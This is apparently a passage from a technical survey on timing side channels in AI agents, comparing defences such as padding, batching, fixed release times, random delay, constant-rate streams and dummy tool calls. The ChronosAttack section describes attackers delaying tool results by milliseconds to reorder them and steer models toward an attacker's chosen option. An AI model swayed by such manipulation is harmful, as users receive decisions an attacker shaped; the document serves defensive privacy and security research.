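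NetEcho counted a reconstruction as successful if it was at least 50% similar to the original, and succeeded in about 95% of cases. That rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the earlier conversations that NetEcho looked up already scored 0.86 for the medical answers and 0.84 for the legal ones on a measure of similarity in meaning, before any reconstruction.

The similarity in wording is better evidence. When the researchers simply gave their local model the victim's actual question, its answers scored 0.27 on the medical set and 0.42 on the legal set. Against GPT-4o's API, NetEcho reached 0.49 on the legal answers, only a small gain. It reached 0.86 against the chatbot built on GPT, which used the same provider but sent its tokens one by one.

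Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tried to identify topics using only the number of tokens in each burst, ignoring token lengths. For the chatbots, this number depends largely on which packets arrive together, so it is close to a timing signal. For the APIs, they also needed packet sizes to calculate it. This attack identified 54% to 78% of topics for DeepSeek and the self-hosted models, but only 10% to 11% for GPT-4o, no better than guessing. When they simulated padding, the full attack fell to about the same levels, so padding would have protected GPT-4o's answers almost completely but left DeepSeek's fairly exposed.

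Adding 20% more packets as dummies reduced accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on average, although accuracy fell to 30% in one of the self-hosted tests. Doubling the number of packets with dummies reduced accuracy to between 12% and 39%.

None of these experiments tested tool calls. NetEcho uses the number and lengths of the tokens in each burst, but not the length of the silences between bursts, so it couldn't distinguish a four-second search from an ordinary gap.

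### A four-second search

Suppose an agent writes "Let me check that.", searches the web, and continues with "Rates rose today." It generates a token every 50 milliseconds, apart from a pause of exactly 4 seconds for the search. The provider releases text every 200 milliseconds and rounds the size of each message up to a multiple of 32 bytes. Leaving out the fixed data around each message, the stream looks like this:

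| Text | Generated | Sent | Real size | Padded size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let me check | 0.06–0.16 s | 0.2 s | 12 bytes | 32 bytes |
| that. | 0.21–0.26 s | 0.4 s | 6 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Rates rose today | 4.26–4.36 s | 4.4 s | 16 bytes | 32 bytes |
| . | 4.41 s | 4.6 s | 1 byte | 32 bytes |

Padding makes all four messages the same size, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about the lengths of the words. But the eavesdropper can still see the 4-second gap between the messages sent at 0.4 and 4.4 seconds.

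Batching moves the ends of a pause without filling it. Each token waits less than 200 milliseconds for the next release, so if the real pause is *g* and the observed pause is *g′*, then

$$|g' - g| < 0.2 \text{ seconds}$$

If the model otherwise writes steadily, a pause of less than 200 milliseconds never causes a release time to pass without a message, and a pause of more than 400 milliseconds always does. For pauses between those lengths, the result depends on when the pause begins. This batching could therefore hide a brief pause but few server-executed tool calls, since even the freight agents' very quick tools added about a second.

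McDonald and Bar Or's batches, which wait for a fixed number of tokens rather than a fixed time, wouldn't hide the search either. If the pause fell between two tokens in a batch of five, the batch would arrive 4.2 seconds after the previous one instead of the usual 0.25 seconds.

Much larger batches would hide more. If a service generated 50 tokens a second and sent 56 at a time, it would send a message every 1.1 seconds. An extra half-second would then be hard to notice, but four extra seconds would still stand out. To hide a delay that long, the provider would have to hold text back for about as long as the tool runs.

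Injected packets could fill the pause if the server kept sending them while the tool ran. In McDonald and Bar Or's configuration, fake packets are roughly twice as frequent as real ones. With 20 real and 40 fake packets a second, the rate would drop from 60 to 40 during the search. An observer could probably detect the drop by counting packets, since 4 seconds would contain 160 instead of 240. The server could send more fake packets whenever the model stops, but it would then have to keep the total rate steady throughout the response.

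Under this sort of defence, an observer could still tell that the agent had probably called a tool, though hidden reasoning or server load could also explain the pause. The observer could time the pause to within about 0.2 seconds, and two calls with visible text between them would still appear as two pauses. Identifying the tool would become harder only if the tools' durations differed by only a few tenths of a second, or if the observer had relied on the size of a small result.

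These defences change even less for client-executed tools, because the provider's batching affects only the end of the response before the pause. They also don't hide anything from a user who is timing the agent, because the user's software discards the padding and fake packets, and the text on the screen still stops for 4 seconds.

### Agent traffic under padding

AgentPrint's threat model already includes these defences, with the provider combining tokens generated within a short time and padding each packet to a multiple of, for example, 32 bytes. Zhang and colleagues recorded traffic from ChatGPT, one of the chatbots the NetEcho group considered well protected, and still recognised most kinds of agent behaviour.

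This is less surprising given that rounding up to a multiple of 32 bytes adds at most 31 bytes to a message, which can disguise a short word but not a 1.4-megabyte image. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't compare protected with unprotected traffic, and ChatGPT may not have had the same defences when they recorded its traffic. Their results show that the recorded traffic was still informative, but not how much any defence had reduced the attacker's accuracy.

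The 2026 experiment on teams of agents gives a rough idea of what better size padding might achieve. Pouryousef and colleagues didn't pad or batch the traffic, but they did test their classifier without packet sizes, and it still identified the team's task more than half the time. They conclude that padding packet sizes alone wouldn't hide what agents are doing. Batching might have lowered the accuracy further, because the classifier could still use how the packets were grouped.

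They also tried two low-overhead countermeasures on ordinary conversations, where the classifier had to identify which of ten models was answering. Adding instructions around the user's prompt reduced its accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's wording is, reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. Both measures change the text the model writes, so they would do little to disguise how long a tool takes to run.

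## Releasing responses on a fixed schedule

Size padding and short batches do not hide a pause of several seconds. To hide it, a provider has to change when responses arrive, fill the pause with dummy traffic, or make responses without a tool call as slow as those with one. These measures add waiting time, bandwidth or fees.

Consider an agent that answers in about 2 seconds without a tool and 3 seconds with one, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds in both cases. Out of 1,000 responses, 900 use no tool, 90 use an ordinary one, and 10 use a very slow one and take a minute. The provider runs the tools and sends each answer in one piece. With these invented numbers, five possible measures compare as follows:

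| Measure | Average wait | Other cost | Hides ordinary tool calls from |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 s | None | Nobody |
| Hold every response for 64 s | 64 s | None | User and on-path observer |
| Release only at 4, 16 or 64 s | 4.6 s | None | User and on-path observer |
| Add a random delay | 6.7 s | None | Anyone who can't repeat the question, and only partly |
| Send a constant-rate stream | 2.7 s | Dummy data in every response | On-path observer |
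| Make dummy tool calls | 3.6 s | Ten times as many tool calls | User, on-path observer and partly the service called |

The first three measures and the last change only timing, so the provider would also have to pad responses to hide their size from an on-path observer.

No published study appears to have tested any of the five against someone trying to detect an agent's tool calls. In the closest tests on language models, the defences hid cache hits or the rhythm of streamed text. The longest record of defences and later attacks comes from research on website visits over Tor.

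### Three release times

If every response arrives after 64 seconds, its timing reveals nothing about tools, but few users would wait a minute for a two-second answer. Delaying every response to match the slowest one is more practical when the slowest one is still fast. In its strictest setting, *Mirage* delays every cache hit until a miss would have finished. This raised the response time on one small model from about 44 to 476 milliseconds, which is still under half a second.

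The provider could lower the maximum to 4 seconds and send slower responses as soon as they are ready. That would hide most ordinary calls but expose the exact length of every slow one. Holding each response until the next of several set times hides those lengths too. If the set times are 4, 16 and 64 seconds, a response ready after 20 seconds and one ready after 60 both arrive at 64.

The number of set times limits how much an observer can learn. Let *S* be the secret, such as which tools the agent called, and *O* the release time the observer sees. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. The information that *O* gives about *S* is the entropy of *O* minus whatever uncertainty about *O* would remain for someone who already knew *S*. It can't exceed the entropy of *O*, which is largest when all *k* release times are equally likely:

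$$I(S;O) = H(O) - H(O \mid S) \le H(O) \le \log_2 k$$

Three release times therefore reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58, bits per response. About 99% of the example agent's responses arrive at 4 seconds and 1% at 64, so its release times have an entropy of only about 0.08 bits per response.

The bound assumes that the provider chooses the release times without regard to the secret, measures them from when the request arrives, and always releases the response on time. It also assumes that nothing else about the response, such as its length, reveals the secret.

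The bound applies to the average over responses, so a rare response can reveal more. If a response arrives at 64 seconds, the observer can be almost certain that the example agent used a slow tool.

A limit of 1.58 bits does not prevent an observer from learning whether the agent used a tool, because that yes-or-no answer contains at most 1 bit. How well the schedule hides the answer depends on the release times. If the provider moved the first release from 4 to 2.5 seconds, the limit would stay the same, but 84% of the responses without a tool would be ready by then and 84% of those with an ordinary tool would not. The observer could classify responses as well as if there were no defence, and most users whose question needed a tool would wait 16 seconds.

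The bound is more useful when the secret is which tool ran. With *k* release times, an attacker's chance of guessing a secret correctly can rise by at most a factor of *k*. If the attacker's best guess among many tools would be right 2% of the time without timing information, three release times can raise that to at most 6%.

Asking the same question repeatedly also weakens this defence. If the delays follow bell curves, 2.3% of ordinary tool responses take longer than 4 seconds, compared with 0.003% of responses without a tool. A user who asked the same question 100 times would have a 90% chance of seeing at least one late response if the agent used a tool each time, and a 0.3% chance if it never did. Moving the first release to 5 seconds would reduce the 90% chance to about 0.3%, but make most users wait another second. Real delays have longer tails than bell curves, so the provider would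 have to use its own measurements to choose the release time.

### Why random delay fades

A provider might instead add a different random delay to each response. As in the voice example, an attacker who sets a threshold midway between averages of 2 and 3 seconds is wrong about 16% of the time when the standard deviation is 0.5 seconds. The variances of independent delays add, so a random delay with a standard deviation of 2 seconds raises the overall standard deviation to about 2.06 seconds. A threshold midway between the new averages is then only 0.24 standard deviations from each, and the attacker is wrong about 40% of the time.

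That is good protection against someone who sees the response once. A user can ask again. If a tool adds *d* seconds, the agent's own standard deviation is *σ*, the random delay's is *s*, and the attacker averages *n* responses, the error rate is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. With 16 repeats, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 0.52 seconds and the error rate to about 17%, almost what it was without the defence. To cancel the random delay completely, the attacker needs (*σ*<sup>2</sup> + *s*<sup>2</sup>)/*σ*<sup>2</sup> repeats, which is 17 here. Doubling the random delay's standard deviation to 4 seconds raises this to only 65.

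The calculation assumes that both kinds of response are equally common and that their delays follow bell curves. It also assumes that the attacker knows the averages, the agent makes the same choice every time, and the delays are independent. A provider could break the last assumption by giving identical questions identical delays, but the attacker could reword the question.

Adding random delay also slows responses. The server can't add a negative delay, so a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 seconds needs an average of about 4 seconds to keep negative values rare. Releasing responses at set times makes the user wait less and hides more timing information.

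An exponential delay, which is usually short and occasionally long, would have the same standard deviation with an average of only 2 seconds. But the delay would often be close to zero, so an attacker who used the fastest of 16 responses, instead of their average, would be wrong only about 9% of the time.

An on-path observer usually can't repeat the question, so the error rate may stay at 40%. But the observer can retrain a classifier on delayed traffic, as Lugoloobi and colleagues did for browser agents.

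### Predictive mitigation

*Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015) notes that adding random delay controls timing leaks only for specific workloads, and that other researchers have built covert timing channels that still work despite it. Predictive mitigation, introduced in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010), limits the total leak over a whole series of outputs.

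The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready, using only information that isn't secret. It holds an early output until the predicted time. If an output is late, the observer learns that the prediction failed, and the mitigator moves to a slower schedule. According to Askarov and colleagues, this class of mitigators can keep the leak within any chosen limit, but with reduced performance.

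A simple version for the example agent would release every response at 4 seconds until one missed that deadline. It would then release every response at 16 seconds, and after another miss at 64. The release times never decrease, so an observer learns only when the two changes happened. For *n* responses, the number of possible sequences is

$$\frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}$$

For 100 responses, this gives 5,151 possible sequences, which can reveal at most 12.3 bits in total. If each response could use any of the three release times, the sequence could reveal up to 158 bits.

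Occasional slow tool calls make this version impractical. The first response that takes a minute would move the agent to the 64-second schedule, and every later answer would take 64 seconds. If one response in a hundred were this slow, most users would reach this point within 70 questions. The provider could return to the 4-second schedule after a while, but each return would allow another leak.

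The Deterland study adds that the workload of a real virtual machine is hard to predict, and that a mitigator can't distinguish harmless variation from variation that reveals secrets, so it delays outputs needlessly.

The closest test on a language model is Isonomy, whose faster mode disguises cache hits using predictive mitigation with a randomised release time. Sun and Xiao found that this mode added at most 0.25 seconds to the 90th-percentile time to first token, and they recommend it for servers with predictable prompt-processing times. Tool calls are harder to disguise this way because even the best method Liu and colleagues tested predicted their durations poorly.

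### Constant-rate streams

While a server waits for a tool, it can send encrypted dummy packets instead of delaying the answer. An on-path observer can't tell these packets from real ones, and the user still gets the answer almost as soon as it is ready. The user's software discards the dummies, though, so they don't hide the wait from the user.

The example agent's provider could send one 500-byte packet every 50 milliseconds, using padding when there is no text to send, and stop after 4, 16 or 64 seconds. An observer would learn only the stopping time, so the log<sub>2</sub> *k* bound applies again. The stream would total 40 kilobytes after 4 seconds and 640 kilobytes after 64 seconds. That is practical for text, but a 1.4-megabyte image would take 140 seconds at this rate. To deliver the image in 4 seconds, the provider would have to send 1.4 megabytes in every 4-second stream, even for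 short text answers, or use a faster stream for images, which would reveal which responses contain them.

In their tests on streamed text, McDonald and Bar Or preferred fake packets at random intervals over constant timing, because constant timing can delay real tokens.

Researchers have studied the constant-rate approach most closely as a way to hide which website someone is visiting. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017) explains that one early design, BuFLO, sends packets of a fixed size at a fixed rate for at least a set time. If a page takes longer to load, the stream continues until it finishes, so the stream's duration still reveals the loading time. According to *How Unique is Your .onion?* (2017), BuFLO's evaluators concluded that loading time and total size took a lot of overhead to hide and could still be used to distinguish websites. Agents have the same problem because a tool call often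 shows mainly in how long the response takes.

A later design, Tamaraw, uses separate rates for incoming and outgoing packets and rounds up the number of packets in each direction to a multiple of a set number. Pages of similar size then produce identical traffic.

*Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense* (Juarez, Imani and colleagues, 2015) reports that pages took two to three times as long to load under the BuFLO defence and its successors. BuFLO and one successor also more than doubled the traffic.

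Juarez and colleagues proposed WTF-PAD, a defence with less overhead that never delays real packets. After each real packet, it draws a waiting time from a distribution based on ordinary web traffic. If no other real packet arrives in that time, it sends a dummy and then a fake burst, so that a long gap looks like more activity. This reduced the accuracy of the best attack at the time from 91% to 20%, with less than 60% extra traffic. *Deep Fingerprinting* (2018), which introduced the classifier of that name used in the ANT tests, reports that Tor's developers had already said they preferred this kind of padding.

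The protection didn't last. Rahman and colleagues report that Deep Fingerprinting reached 90% accuracy against WTF-PAD. Khajavi and Wang (2025), in *Lightening the Load*, collected the strongest published attack on each of several defences:

| Defence | Method | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | Fills unusually long gaps | 96.6% |
| FRONT | Adds random dummies, mainly to early bursts | 95.9% |
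| Surakav | Imitates realistic timing with a neural network | 81.5% |
| RegulaTor | Reshapes only the sensitive parts of a visit | 67.4% |
| Tamaraw | Sends at a constant rate and rounds up the total | 25.3% |

Tamaraw did best, and it is the only one of the five with a proven limit on how accurate any possible attack can be. If a defence turns several recordings into the same traffic, an attacker's best guess is the website that produced the most of them. If ten recordings look identical and four come from one website, the attacker will be right at most 40% of the time.

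The same reasoning applies to fixed release times. About 990 of the example agent's responses arrive at 4 seconds, and about 900 of those used no tool. An attacker's best guess for each of these responses is therefore "no tool", which is right 91% of the time, hardly better than the 90% they would get without timing.

A defence's proven limit holds only when the proof's conditions are met. Walkie-Talkie, another defence with a proven limit, requires the defender to know the whole recording in advance, and one attack identified 93.9% of the websites that Walkie-Talkie was supposed to protect.

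Khajavi and Wang's defence, Adaptive Tamaraw, reduces the overhead. It starts every visit at the same conservative rate, then switches to a lower-overhead rate once the traffic resembles a known group of pages. In its most private setting, the proven upper limit on attack accuracy stayed below 30%. In its lowest-overhead settings, it reduced total overhead by up to 99 percentage points compared with Tamaraw.

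A provider could copy this idea by grouping an agent's responses, but switching between groups would reveal which group a response belongs to. A single group containing every response that might use a search would protect users better than a separate group for each tool.

### Pacer

*Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, 2019) applied scheduled traffic to cloud servers. An attacker can rent a virtual machine on the same hardware as the victim and infer the victim's traffic from the congestion it causes. Pacer sends packets on a schedule that starts when a request arrives. If the application has nothing ready, Pacer sends a dummy packet.

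This is the main difference from predictive mitigation, which assumes that the attacker may be a client and can recognise dummies. A bad prediction leaks information under predictive mitigation but only slows the service under Pacer.

The application can use a different schedule for each class of request if the class isn't secret. A video site, for instance, can use one schedule for each resolution. An agent's provider could use one for ordinary chats and another for long research tasks, if it doesn't mind revealing which the user chose.

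To test Pacer, Mehta and colleagues streamed four videos 40 times each and trained a neural network to tell them apart. Without Pacer, the network identified the right video with over 99% probability from the times between the server's packets alone. With Pacer, it did no better than guessing, even though it also had the packet sizes.

A simulated video player, which downloads ahead, started about as quickly with Pacer as without it and never had to pause. A medical website was a harder case and is closer to an agent, since users wait for each page:

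| | Covers 99% of initial response times | Covers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Response time compared with no defence | 10 to 18 times | 3 to 5 times |
| Loss of peak throughput | 14.4% | About 30% |

Padding also increased the size of the medical pages by an average of 143%. The shorter schedule was faster, but some requests missed it and timed out. For the example agent, a schedule that covered 99% of responses would last about 4 seconds. The minute-long responses would need a second schedule, and an observer would see when the server used it.

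Two of the prototype's assumptions don't hold for many agents. It supports only services that run on a single server, but an agent may call an outside search engine. It also assumes that the timing of a client's requests reveals no secrets. An agent that runs tools on the user's machine breaks this assumption because it sends the next request when the tool finishes. Mehta and colleagues suggest also running Pacer on the client, which could put that request on a schedule.

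### Dummy tool calls

A provider could also make the agent search the web when it doesn't need to. All the example agent's ordinary responses would then take about 3 seconds. Users would wait less than with a 4-second release, but the agent would make 1,000 tool calls per 1,000 responses instead of 100. If each call cost one cent, the bill would rise from $1 to $10.

The search engine causes only part of the delay, as the freight agents' very quick tools showed. A convincing dummy call must therefore also include the time the model takes to write a request and read the result. The provider can pay to generate the extra tokens or wait for the same length of time.

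A version with less overhead makes a dummy call in half of the responses that don't need a tool. Of the responses that take about 3 seconds, 90 would then contain an ordinary tool call and 450 a dummy call, so an observer who saw a 3-second response would estimate a 17% chance of a real call. But the observer could still tell from a 2-second response that the agent hadn't used a tool.

Dummy calls have an advantage over waiting because the provider doesn't have to predict the delay. When real searches slow down on a busy day, dummy searches do too. But their timing has to match that of real calls closely. If dummy calls finish 0.1 seconds sooner on average, a user who repeats each question 100 times reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.05 seconds and can probably tell dummy calls from real ones. A dummy query that the search engine has cached could easily cause such a difference.

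Dummy calls are the only one of these measures that can also make it harder for the search engine to tell which queries a user needed. But the dummy queries have to look real without containing anything about the user. A query based on the user's question would disclose extra information, just as an unused early call does, and the search engine would soon recognise queries from a short fixed list. Like many early calls, dummy calls should also be limited to read-only tools.

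To hide how many calls the agent made, the provider would have to add dummy calls until every response had the same number. Adding one dummy search wouldn't hide that the agent had made ten real ones, or that a tool had run for a minute.

The idea has a precedent in defences for web browsing. One defence that *Bayes, not Naïve* describes loads a random page in the background along with the one the user wants. It is arguably the easiest of the paper's defences to build, but its protection depends on chance.

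### Delays inside the agent

A provider can delay the finished answer or delay each tool's result before the model reads it. Delaying the tool results can change the answer.

In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh (2026) tested what happens when an agent requests several tools at once and reads the results as they arrive. In one task, the agent chose between three tree-planting programmes using four reports, on equity, heat, tree survival and cost. The model, Qwen3, chose the programme favoured by the equity report in all 30 trials when that report came last, but never when it came first. The reports had the same text in both orders, and the model had instructions not to treat the order as a sign of importance.

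The effect depended on the model and the task. In each of the four newer tasks, a fixed change of order moved at least one model towards the attacker's choice, but never all four models. In an earlier task, the same method reduced how often Gemini made the attacker's choice, from 100% of trials to 7%.

In the simulated timings, the attacker never had to delay a result by more than 151 milliseconds. Randomly padding individual results would disrupt their order far more. If two results are ready 0.2 seconds apart and each gets an independent random delay with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, they swap places about 47% of the time.

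Moafi and Vashagh replayed results in different orders rather than delaying live tools, and none of their tasks had a correct answer. Their experiments therefore show that order can change a decision, but not that padding has made a deployed agent worse.

Preserving the order may not be enough if the provider also changes how the results reach the model. One defence tested waited for all four reports and presented them together in their usual order. Gemini then chose the attacker's option in 60% of trials, compared with 37% when it read the reports one by one without an attack. With only 30 trials each, this difference could be due to chance. Putting the results in random order raised the rate at which Qwen3 chose the attacker's option from 0% in the natural order to 40%. The most reliable defence summarised each report separately before the model compared them, but it also changed some of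 Gemini's choices when there was no attack.

The safest place for a delay is after the model has finished, because the delay then can't affect the model's decision. This protects against the user and an on-path observer, but not against a website that times the intervals between the agent's requests. To hide those intervals, the provider would have to delay the requests themselves, and should then return parallel results in the order they would have arrived without the delay.

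Formal proofs about agents don't necessarily cover these delays. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory system that treats anything from tools or websites as untrusted until a person or a verifying model has confirmed it. The proof assistant Lean checked the system's core guarantees, which imply that an unconfirmed value from untrusted memory can't leave through a web address, search query or file path. The proofs don't cover how long the system takes as seen by an outside party, which the paper lists as a remaining limitation. The model has no clock whose reading could affect its behaviour, but an observer with a clock may be able to time the pause when the agent stops to ask for a confirmation, and the proofs put no limit on what that pause reveals.
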